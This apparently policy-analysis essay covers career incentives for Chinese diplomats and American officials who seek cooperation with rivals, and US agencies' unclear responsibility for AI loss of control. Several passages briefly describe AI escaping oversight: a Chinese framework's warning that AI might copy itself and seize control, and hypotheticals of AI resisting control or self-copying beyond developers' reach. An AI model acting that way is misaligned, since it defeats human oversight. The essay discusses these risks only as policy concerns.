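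During the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies within the Party, Beijing recalled nearly all its ambassadors. Radicals denounced and beat diplomats, and the survivors became reluctant to send their leaders sensitive information. American diplomats had learned a similar lesson from the fate of the China hands, although the Chinese diplomats were treated far worse.

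Today's diplomats are much better educated than the generals of the 1950s, and very few have served in the army. Yet an interviewer for China Leadership Monitor suggested to Martin that they don't seem to behave very differently. Martin attributed this largely to political incentives, because the discipline Zhou imposed made the diplomatic service very responsive to political change.

This history gives diplomats a reason to be rude rather than warm to Americans when they are unsure what their leaders want. A diplomat who gets on well with Americans may have to explain the friendship, while one who insults them is unlikely to be suspected of working for the United States. This is an inference from the history, not a finding from Chinese personnel records.

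### What helps a Chinese diplomat to rise

Chinese law requires diplomats to be competent, loyal and of good political character. Annual reviews of civil servants cover political integrity, ability, diligence, results and honesty. In 2019 the Party put Qi Yu, a personnel official with no diplomatic background, in charge of its organisation inside the foreign ministry. His appointment probably reminded diplomats that the Party cared about their politics as well as their skill.

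Career records are available for 1,357 people who reached the senior ranks between 1949 and 2023. Of these, 180 (about 13 percent) became vice-ministers or reached an equivalent rank. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of senior postings spent abroad was associated with 48 percent lower odds of promotion, which would reduce a 20 percent chance to about 11.5 percent.

A simple explanation for why time abroad has hurt diplomats' careers is that those who stay in Beijing get to know more of the senior colleagues who can help them. Suspicion of people with foreign friends may also be a reason, but if it were the main one, time abroad should have done the most damage in periods of political turmoil, such as the Cultural Revolution, and it did not.

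After 1982, diplomats who had handled international disputes were more likely to be promoted to vice-minister, while experience negotiating treaties made no consistent difference. This doesn't show that the Party rewards hostility, because handling a dispute can mean settling it. The promotion analysis also stops in 2014, five years before the "wolf warrior" diplomats appeared, and doesn't measure what diplomats said in public. Except during the Cultural Revolution, the Party has rarely removed senior diplomats for disciplinary reasons, so most risk a stalled career rather than dismissal.

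### Zhao Lijian and his colleagues

Zhao Lijian is the main example of a diplomat who seemed to benefit from being combative. In July 2019, while posted to Pakistan, he quarrelled on Twitter with Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, and each called the other a disgrace. When he returned to Beijing the next month, young admirers gathered at his office to cheer him, according to the Taipei Times (2020). He soon became a deputy head of the foreign ministry's information department. According to a Bloomberg report cited by China Media Project, the promotion showed other officials that his superiors approved of his style.

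Zhao Lijian became a foreign ministry spokesman in February 2020. The next month he suggested that the US Army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and in November he posted a doctored image of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat. In January 2023 the ministry moved him to its department of boundary and ocean affairs, where he kept his rank but no longer spoke for the ministry. The ministry did not say whether it was punishing him, changing its tone or making a routine transfer.

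Some combative colleagues did better. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman known for sharp exchanges with American officials, became a vice-minister in 2024. Lu Shaye, the ambassador to France who welcomed the label "wolf warrior", became China's special representative for European affairs in 2025.

But milder diplomats rose too. As ambassador to the European Union, Fu Cong played down China's "no limits" partnership with Russia, calling the phrase mere rhetoric. In 2024 he became China's ambassador to the United Nations, one of the ministry's most important posts. Cui Tiankai, the ambassador in Washington, had called theories that the virus came from an American military laboratory "crazy", and he stood by that description after Zhao's tweet. He remained ambassador until 2021, when he was 68.

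Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from Qin Gang's career. He became foreign minister at the end of 2022, and analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's 'Wolf Warrior' diplomacy looks set to continue under Xi Jinping* said that promoting such a prominent wolf warrior meant the aggressive approach would last. But Vermilion China's *China's Face-Change Diplomacy* notes that as ambassador in Washington he had promoted trade without much aggressive language. He had also arranged Xi's meetings with foreign leaders, which gave him time with Xi that few diplomats get. Beijing removed him as foreign minister after seven months, without explanation.

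Liu Jianchao, who ran the Party's department for relations with foreign parties, seemed more conciliatory. After he toured the United States in January 2024, many observers expected him to become foreign minister. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had detained him, and another official took over his department the following month. The government gave no reason at the time, so his removal is not evidence that it punished him for being conciliatory.

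These careers don't show that combative diplomats rise faster. A proper test would compare diplomats of the same age, rank and connections, and check whether those who became more combative later got better posts. It would also need to include diplomats who insulted foreigners and didn't benefit, since they are less likely than Zhao to become famous.

### Whether the insults persuaded anyone abroad

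Chinese diplomats could be using harsh language simply to do their job, if it wins over foreigners. Daniel Mattingly and James Sundquist tested whether it does in a 2020 study of 4,677 people in India. Each participant saw five tweets, which were either friendly messages from China, Chinese attacks on the United States or posts about entertainment.

The friendly messages, which mentioned Chinese aid during the pandemic, improved opinions of China by about a tenth of a standard deviation on most measures. The attacks had almost no effect in May. Mattingly and Sundquist repeated the experiment in June, days after a border clash in which at least 20 Indian soldiers died. The friendly messages still improved opinions of China, but the attacks now lowered participants' opinions of the Chinese people and raised their opinions of Americans. The participants were mostly young people who read English,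 and Mattingly and Sundquist had not originally planned to compare the two months.

Experiments elsewhere also suggest that the insults fail. Jost cites research in which hostile Chinese messages increased Americans' support for hard-line policies towards China. Such messages lowered opinions of China in Japan, Taiwan and, most of all, South Korea, according to Waseda University's *Impact of China’s “Wolf Warrior Diplomacy” on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026).

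Chinese diplomats may have used insults to impress people at home. In the South China Morning Post's *China wants its diplomats to show more fighting spirit*, a Beijing scholar said that senior diplomats must know they are damaging China's image, but probably choose not to care because aggression helps their careers. This was his own judgement, not something diplomats had told him. The leadership might also have believed, wrongly, that the insults would silence critics abroad.

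### Ambition, orders and public opinion

If ambition drove the change, individual diplomats should have gone further than their superiors asked, especially after Zhao was promoted. If they were following orders, many of them should have changed their tone at about the same time and changed it back when the orders changed. If they were responding to nationalism, their tone should have followed public opinion.

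Public opinion does not explain well why the wolf warriors emerged when they did. Jost points out that nationalism has been prominent in China since the 1990s, and finds little evidence of a large enough change in the late 2010s. Twitter is also blocked in China, although the insults still reached people there and made Zhao popular.

There is better evidence for the influence of orders. In 2019 Xi reportedly told diplomats to show a "fighting spirit". In May 2021 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should present a more "lovable" image, but the official summary also mentioned a struggle over public opinion. In *Leader of the Pack?*, Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller (2022) scored about 200,000 English-language tweets that Chinese diplomats and state media posted before and after the summary appeared. They compared accounts in OECD countries, which are mostly rich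 democracies, with accounts elsewhere.

For example, if the OECD accounts moved from 40 to 45 on a friendliness scale while the others moved from 60 to 62, the OECD accounts would have become 3 points friendlier relative to the others. In the real data, the relative change was usually between 0.1 and 0.15 of a standard deviation. That is about the difference between a tweet calling for international collaboration on the origins of Covid, "not blame", and one saying that more countries were approving Chinese vaccines.

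This small shift suggests that some diplomats followed a signal from the top. But both groups of accounts had received the same signal, so comparing them can't show how much it changed their tone overall. The study also found no consistent change in average tone when the summary appeared. A much clearer change came in late March 2021, when the tweets became more hostile after American and Chinese officials argued publicly in Alaska.

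Jost thinks foreign criticism was the underlying cause. In his account, Chinese leaders felt threatened by growing American criticism of their right to govern, so they had their diplomats fight back, and relaxed when the criticism softened under President Biden. Later events partly support him. The Diplomat (2025) reports that Chinese ambassadors turned combative after Trump's return in Costa Rica, Panama and Colombia, where the United States was putting pressure on Chinese interests. But the timing is hard to interpret because foreign governments were also reacting to the Chinese diplomats.

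Diplomats also obey orders to be aggressive partly because obedience helps their careers. Martin's history suggests that Chinese diplomats have learned to follow the current line and avoid seeming disloyal. That fear would push them to be tough when the line is unclear, and polite when Xi plainly wants politeness. Ambition may explain why Zhao went further than most, but orders better explain why the whole ministry changed course.

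### How reports reach Chinese leaders

Leaders can misjudge a rival even if no official exaggerates. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* (Jost, 2023) argues that the risk depends on how the diplomatic, military and intelligence agencies report to the leader. In an integrated system, the agencies take part in decisions and can challenge one another's reports. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check the others' reports. In a fragmented system, the agencies struggle to reach the leader.

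*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025) reviews the book in which Jost tested this on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated systems achieved their aims in international crises more often than other leaders. The type of system was a better predictor of their success than whether the country was a democracy.

China provides several of Jost's cases. In 1962 Mao still consulted his agencies when he feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan, but by 1969 the Cultural Revolution had cut him off from them. That year he had Chinese troops ambush Soviet forces on the border, expecting Moscow to ease tensions, but the crisis got worse. Some Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so serious. Jost also blames poor exchange of information between agencies for China's misjudgements in its 1979 war with Vietnam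 and in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

Mastro objects that Jost treats the agencies' information as clearer than it usually is. Officials may not know how a rival will react, and a leader can ignore an accurate report because it contradicts what he already believes. The effects of the reporting system are also hard to separate from those of fear. In 1969 Mao had cut himself off from his officials, who also had good reason to fear telling him he was wrong.

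Leaders may deliberately choose siloed institutions, because well-informed officials who talk to one another can threaten them. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes China's institutions under Xi as siloed. If that is right, a technology regulator could learn that a Chinese AI system was resisting human control while the diplomats discussing AI with Washington knew nothing about it. This is an inference from his theory, and there is no public record of such a case.

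### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

Loss of control over AI appears in Chinese official documents. Preventing it is one of the principles of AI governance in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025. The national cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency centre wrote the framework under the country's internet regulator. In the first version, published a year earlier, they warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Both versions are guidance rather than law, and they also cover more familiar problems such as leaks of personal data and illegal content.

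More senior bodies have mentioned the subject in broader terms. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, said AI should always remain under human control. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 require the state to strengthen its monitoring and supervision of AI risks, but do not mention loss of control.

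The word "controllable" is ambiguous in these texts. Sometimes it means that people can direct an AI system. But in the same speech Xi also called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. An official who promises controllable AI may therefore be thinking about American export restrictions on chips.

### Raising the danger without seeming to accept American limits

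An official who warns in general terms about loss of control over AI is probably safe, because he can quote Xi and the framework. He can also blame the danger on reckless American companies, which would let him sound both cautious about AI and tough on a rival.

Some AI safety measures are probably riskier for Chinese officials to propose than others. Limiting the computing power used to train AI may make sense for safety, but an official who suggested it could seem to be endorsing American policy, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, China objected to the American restrictions. Two months later, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The Chinese government tied safety to the wider rivalry in both cases, but neither case shows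 what its officials privately thought.

Approval from top leaders can reduce the career risk. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which made it safer for Chinese officials to defend that limit. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026 may likewise make it safer for them to discuss loss of control of AI. Officials could also raise the subject at the United Nations, or in the international AI organisation that China proposed in 2025, without appearing to carry out an American request.

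That protection would last only as long as the leadership's approval. If relations worsened and Xi ended the dialogue, officials who had argued for it might be accused of trusting the Americans too much, even if they had been right about AI.

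## When reducing risk with a rival has helped a career

American officials who want to cooperate with a rival also need the president's protection, and some presidents can give more of it than others. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and his 1972 visit to China was a success at home. A president with a less hawkish reputation might have been accused of appeasement for making the same trip.

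### Why voters may trust a hawk to make peace

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) presents a model to explain such cases. In the model, the president knows more than voters about whether a deal with the rival would be safe, but voters aren't sure how much he likes deals for their own sake. They therefore treat his proposal as evidence, and how much they learn from it depends on who makes it.

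In an invented example, voters think there is a 40 percent chance that a deal would be safe. A dove would propose every safe deal and 80 percent of unsafe ones, while a hawk would propose only half of the safe deals and 5 percent of the unsafe ones. A proposal from the dove should therefore raise voters' estimate that the deal is safe to only 45 percent, while one from the hawk should raise it to 87 percent. But the hawk would propose a deal only 23 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the dove. An earlier version of the model, Cukierman and Tommasi (1997), implies that leaders reverse their usual policy mainly in extreme and unlikely circumstances.

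Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In one, which they describe for general readers (Mattes and Weeks 2018), 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027, a time of great tension with China. Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. The president then either withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, or changed nothing.

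Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points and of the hawkish one by 12. Respondents who then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture punished both presidents, but the dove more. Those who learned that China had responded with friendship rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. Respondents were also more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and more likely to see a hawk who made one as a moderate.

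So a good result may not protect a dove. But even the hawk lost some approval at first, and people's answers about a hypothetical president are weak evidence of how they would vote.

Candidates have reason to acquire a hawkish reputation before they take office. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Jeffrey Friedman (2022) asked people to rate hypothetical presidential candidates whose positions he drew at random from a list of 52. On every issue he tested, respondents saw candidates with hawkish positions as stronger leaders, although they did not consistently prefer the hawkish policies. He found a similar pattern in three decades of election surveys. Voters were more likely to back candidates they thought would raise defence spending, even though most did not want it raised.

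In 1960, fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted to spend more on defence, but John F. Kennedy's advisers thought that promising a military build-up would make him look vigorous and Nixon complacent. A leader who sounds tougher than the public wants has therefore not necessarily misread the polls.

The hawk's advantage may exist only where leaders face elections. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, notes that two of the most famous peacemakers, Mikhail Gorbachev of the Soviet Union and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, were doves. Neither had to win over voters, so they could make bold offers, while their hawkish partners, Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin, won support for the agreements at home. Mao told Nixon that he preferred to deal with right-wing leaders because they could do what the left only talked about. Goldfien studied two rivalries that ended well, so we can't tell from his cases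 how often the same pairing of leaders fails. Making peace can also be dangerous for leaders who don't face elections. Egyptian extremists assassinated Sadat in 1981, two years after he signed the treaty with Israel.

Goldfien also argues that hawks are especially credible only to people who know less than the hawks do. If so, a hawkish reputation should help an official less with a supervisor who has read the same intelligence than with Congress or the press. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested officials.

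### What a dovish president has to pay

A dove can still get an agreement with a rival through Congress, but usually at a higher price. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, worked this out in a model of arms control treaties and compared it with the history of four agreements. In the model, a president values what the country has left to spend at home, plus a share of whatever it is contesting with the rival:

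*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources that the country devotes to its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is higher for more hawkish presidents. Suppose each side devotes 25 percent and a treaty would cut both shares to 15 percent. The table shows the value of each outcome to two imaginary presidents.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
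|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The moderate loses if the rival cheats on an agreement, so he signs only if he trusts the rival. The dove wants to cut military spending and would sign even if he expected cheating. Senators who know this can't treat the dove's signature as evidence that the rival will comply.

Voters can learn something from a well-informed, hawkish senator who endorses the treaty. The president can win that senator over by spending more on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is informative even when everybody knows how much the president spent to get it, because the senator would have demanded more if the rival had seemed untrustworthy.

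Nixon conceded little to win support for the 1972 agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. He promised the military a new submarine and bomber, but he wanted both anyway. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter, whom many senators considered soft, needed an endorsement for the follow-up treaty, SALT II. In return for his support, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat with conservative views on defence, asked Carter to raise military spending by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had planned 3 percent and eventually offered about 4. The deal still seemed possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

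The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia without a vote against it. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 was similar and in some respects less ambitious, but it passed by only 71 to 26, after he had committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons. The two presidents had different reputations, but Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and Democrats and Republicans had become more hostile to each other. Kreps and colleagues concede that they can't easily tell hawkishness from partisanship.

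Their list of 15 major arms control agreements is also suggestive. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which won approval, while Democratic presidents signed six, four of which won approval. But even if party made no difference, both failures would fall to Democrats by chance about one time in seven.

Presidents also have to satisfy people inside the government. Elizabeth Saunders, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, argues in a 2024 book that advisers, legislators and military leaders constrain a president's decisions about war more directly than voters do, according to Brookings' *The insiders' game* (2024). She thinks this tends to make wartime policy more hawkish. In Democracy Paradox's *Elizabeth Saunders on How Democracies Wage War and Make Peace* (2024), she notes that many people with strong misgivings about using force go along with it anyway.

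Citing earlier research, Goldfien writes that dovish leaders who face elections often appoint hawkish advisers to protect themselves. Obama, for example, kept Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and in December 2009 agreed to send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan. A dovish president who appoints hawks has fewer senior posts to offer doves, so an ambitious official may do better with a hawkish reputation whichever party wins.

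### Officials who did well

In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing to arrange the president's visit. He was known for his unsentimental writing on nuclear strategy. The few aides with him included John Holdridge, a China specialist who had joined the Foreign Service in 1948 and stayed through the purge of the 1950s, and Winston Lord, a young member of Kissinger's staff. Nixon had ordered the trip himself, and because it was secret, Kissinger and his aides didn't have to defend it until Nixon announced the result on television.

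All three rose afterwards. Kissinger became secretary of state in 1973. Lord became ambassador to China, and Holdridge became ambassador to Singapore and later Indonesia. Each also served as the State Department's senior official for East Asia. But Kissinger had picked able people whom he trusted, and they might have risen without the trip.

The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, dealt with the frequent and dangerous harassment between their navies' ships and aircraft. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, set rules for manoeuvring at close quarters and required the navies to meet every year to review their behaviour. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop.

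The chief American negotiator was John Warner, a Republican who had served in the Navy and the Marines and had campaigned for Nixon. He became secretary of the Navy shortly before he signed the agreement. The Navy wanted the rules because its sailors were at risk, and the signing took place at Nixon's Moscow summit, so Warner had the support of both the Navy and the president. Virginia elected him to the Senate in 1978, and he served there for thirty years. As a leading Republican on the Armed Services Committee, he supported Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia.

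President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. The United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush acted without a treaty, so no senator could demand anything in return for a vote. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

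Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already proposed scrapping the Army's nuclear artillery shells. According to his memoirs, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney's civilian policy staff had strongly opposed the idea. Bush adopted it after the coup, when he asked for bold proposals. Powell later became secretary of state and Cheney vice-president, but both had just helped to win the Gulf War, which probably did far more for their reputations than the nuclear cuts did.

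That autumn, as the Soviet Union broke up, Sam Nunn and a Democratic colleague in the House proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the country. They withdrew the plan when other politicians objected to foreign aid during a recession. Two weeks later Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican, won Senate approval by 86 to 8 for a $400 million programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, which they presented as defence spending rather than aid. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear warheads on their territory.

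Ashton Carter was a physicist whose Harvard study of the danger had helped persuade senators. He ran the programme at the Pentagon from 1993 and became defence secretary in 2015. It is less clear that the politicians gained. Nunn was highly respected by both parties when he retired from the Senate in 1997. Lugar won three more elections, but in 2012 he lost a Republican primary to an opponent who accused him of being too close to Obama. Conservative activists held his vote for New START against him, along with his votes for Obama's Supreme Court nominees.

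### Officials who paid for cooperation

Nixon's arms negotiators fared worse than the aides who went to Beijing. Soon after Congress approved the 1972 missile agreements, the administration carried out what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to placate hawks. Gerard Smith, who had run the agency and led the negotiations, left the government in early 1973, though Carter later brought him back. General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks, lost that role after Henry Jackson, the Senate's leading hawk on arms control, objected to him.

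Allison's successor, Edward Rowny, was a protégé of Jackson's. Rowny resigned in 1979 rather than support SALT II, and two years later Reagan made him chief negotiator for talks on long-range missiles. So officers could harm their careers by helping a hawkish president reach an agreement, while one who rejected the next agreement was promoted. Nixon's reputation had protected him but not those officers, and he secured some of that protection by sacrificing officials.

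Paul Nitze had one of the most hawkish reputations in Washington. He had been the main author of a 1950 policy paper calling for a huge military build-up, and had campaigned against SALT II. In July 1982 he was negotiating with the Soviet Union in Geneva over medium-range missiles in Europe. He and his counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the nearby mountains and drafted a compromise that neither government had authorised. Each side would have had 75 missile launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up its planned Pershing II missiles, which the Soviet leaders especially feared.

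Both governments rejected the plan. Nitze nevertheless kept his job, received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1985 and became a senior adviser on arms control to Reagan and his secretary of state. Kvitsinsky became ambassador to West Germany. But in January 1983 Reagan dismissed Eugene Rostow, the head of the arms control agency, who had backed Nitze. Rostow had also quarrelled with conservative senators over appointments, so his support for Nitze was at most part of the reason. Nitze's record as a hawk may have protected him, although the White House also needed an experienced negotiator.

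General Mark Milley's case shows that the penalty can come years later, when a new president takes office. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. He later testified that intelligence had suggested China feared an American attack, and that he had called to prevent a misunderstanding. He said he had coordinated the calls with the defence secretary's office, but Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January, denied authorising the second one.

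When a book revealed the calls in September 2021, several Republicans demanded Milley's resignation. President Biden supported him, and he finished his term in 2023. Donald Trump wrote that in earlier times the punishment for such a call would have been death. On his last day in office, Biden gave Milley a pre-emptive pardon. Within days of Trump's return to office, the Pentagon removed Milley's security detail, suspended his clearance and ordered a review of whether to reduce his rank. The calls were only one of Trump's grievances, since Milley had also criticised him publicly. Even if the calls worked, Milley could not point to a visible result.

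### Rebuilding channels with China under Biden

China cut off several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon over American territory damaged relations again. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat in Vienna that May, and cabinet secretaries visited Beijing over the summer. In November Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks and begin discussions on AI.

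Several of the officials involved had records that made them hard to portray as soft on China. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, had co-written a well-known 2018 essay criticising the old hopes for engagement, and in 2021 he said the era of engagement was over. The administration also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips while reopening the channels. In February 2024 the Senate confirmed Campbell as deputy secretary of state by 92 votes to 5. The work didn't block his promotion, but there is no evidence that it caused it.

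The State Department drew criticism in May 2023, when news reports revealed that it had delayed sanctions and export controls against China after the balloon incident to limit the damage to relations. Rick Waters, the career diplomat who ran its China office, stepped down from that post the next month. There is no public evidence that he was being punished, and he later took a senior job at a political risk consultancy.

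Most of the senior appointees left when Biden did, as they would have done whatever their China policy. Sullivan became a professor at Harvard. Trump revoked his security clearance in 2025, but also revoked those of Biden and many other opponents who had nothing to do with the talks. The channels themselves produced little that voters could see.

### When cooperation is safest, and how far to trust the examples

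In most of the successful cases, the president had clearly asked for the work. Powell's idea didn't succeed until Bush wanted proposals like it, and Nitze's compromise failed partly because nobody had asked for it. Smith and Allison had clear orders and still weren't protected, but an official who acts without one is more exposed.

It also helped when a security agency had something to gain. The Navy wanted fewer collisions, and the Nunn-Lugar programme ran through the Pentagon as a form of defence. An official could support either effort for reasons unrelated to trusting Moscow. Both also produced countable results, such as fewer incidents and fewer warheads.

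Stephen Biegun was promoted even though the negotiations he led with North Korea for Trump produced no lasting agreement. The Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary of state in December 2019 by 90 votes to 3. Trump had wanted the talks, and his threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea made it hard to call him soft. Such political cover may matter more to an official's career than whether the talks succeed.

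These cases are a poor guide to an official's odds, though, because people remember them for succeeding or for causing a scandal. Suppose 100 officials each propose cooperation with a rival, and superiors adopt ten of the proposals. If eight of the ten officials whose proposals were adopted later win promotion, and 18 of the other 90 do, a historian who studies only the adopted proposals will find a promotion rate of 80 percent, but the rate for all 100 officials is 26 percent. If 40 percent of comparable colleagues who proposed nothing won promotion, making a proposal would look like a mistake on average.

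Seniority also biases these examples. Kissinger and Powell were already near the top when they did this work, and presidents give delicate negotiations to people they already favour. As with the Chinese diplomats, a fair test would need comparable colleagues, here people who worked on other subjects. It would also need to include junior negotiators, and proposals that supervisors rejected before anyone outside the office heard of them, where a career penalty would be hardest to see.

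## Which agency is responsible for loss of control of AI

An official who proposes cooperation with a rival usually works for an agency that deals with that rival, but an American official who worries about loss of control of AI may find that it is nobody's job. Although several agencies work on advanced AI, in December 2026 no federal law made any of them responsible for keeping AI systems under human control.

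### How missions shape what officials notice

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government rarely acts as a single decision-maker. Much of what it does comes from the routines of its agencies, or from bargaining among officials whose stances depend on which agency they lead. On 4 October 1962, officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that photographed Soviet missiles took place ten days later. Allison blamed much of the delay on a quarrel over whether the Air Force or the CIA should fly the plane.

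Benjamin Friedman's point that agencies play up the dangers that suit their existing staff resembles an older argument by Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he wrote that the dominant group in an agency fights for the agency's "essence", meaning the missions and capabilities the group thinks the agency should have. For example, the pilots who ran the Air Force cared much more about flying combat aircraft than about carrying Army troops.

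James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that agency heads value autonomy more than growth, and so might turn down a larger role for their agency. In his account, they look for popular tasks that nobody else performs, and avoid tasks that differ from the agency's core work or would anger people it depends on. Wilson attributes the FBI's reluctance to pursue drug criminals to J. Edgar Hoover's fear that dealers would bribe his agents.

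Suppose an American company's AI system copies itself to computers where its developers can't stop it, and no foreign state is involved. If Allison is right, officials will notice the parts of this event their routines are meant to find. Intelligence officers mostly collect information about foreigners, and the law restricts what they may collect about Americans. So they are better placed to notice China stealing the system than the system misbehaving inside an American company.

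Halperin's argument implies that agencies will compete for the parts of AI policy that serve their existing missions, such as weapons and codebreaking, and leave the rest. Wilson's reasoning suggests that agency heads will avoid the job of preventing loss of control until public alarm makes it popular, because a few rich companies may resist, success is invisible, and failure could be a disaster.

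These predictions don't depend on anyone's fear of looking soft. They also differ from those of the threshold model, in which officials neglect a danger because its harm is slow or hard to trace to them. If missions matter more, we would expect officials to neglect even a sudden, traceable accident at an American company, but to pay attention to a slow danger from abroad.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

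The main federal office for testing advanced AI models opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Companies choose whether to let it test their models.

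The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says that the British institute has almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

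In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration removed him partly because it disliked the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no explanation, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

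The centre also had little influence on the Commerce Department's major decision that summer to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its staff seem to have tested the models days before they went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the investor David Sacks. That struggle resembles the bargaining Allison described.

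In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more prominence and money.

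Kratsios may not make testing a priority. In January 2026 he told Congress that the centre should concentrate on standards because NIST is good at them, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. That makes standards close to what Halperin meant by an agency's essence. The centre says it works on "demonstrable risks". These can include loss of control, since a tester can show that a model disobeys instructions, but the term applies most readily to dangers that somebody can already reproduce.

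There is no sign that Burns lost his job because of his views on loss of control. But many of the people who best understand the problem have worked for the leading AI companies, and some may now hesitate to take a government post that can end within a week.

### The other claimants

Five other organisations could claim responsibility for handling loss of control of AI. One is the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which provides AI to the armed forces, including Maven, a command and battlefield intelligence system. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, describes its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office removed most of its leaders' names from its website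 after it was renamed in 2026, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven. If Maven failed, outsiders would struggle to work out who was responsible.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center, mainly to protect American AI systems from foreign theft and sabotage. Nuclear specialists at the Energy Department have tested whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The department's largest AI task is the Genesis Mission, which uses department data and supercomputers to speed up research, according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP*.

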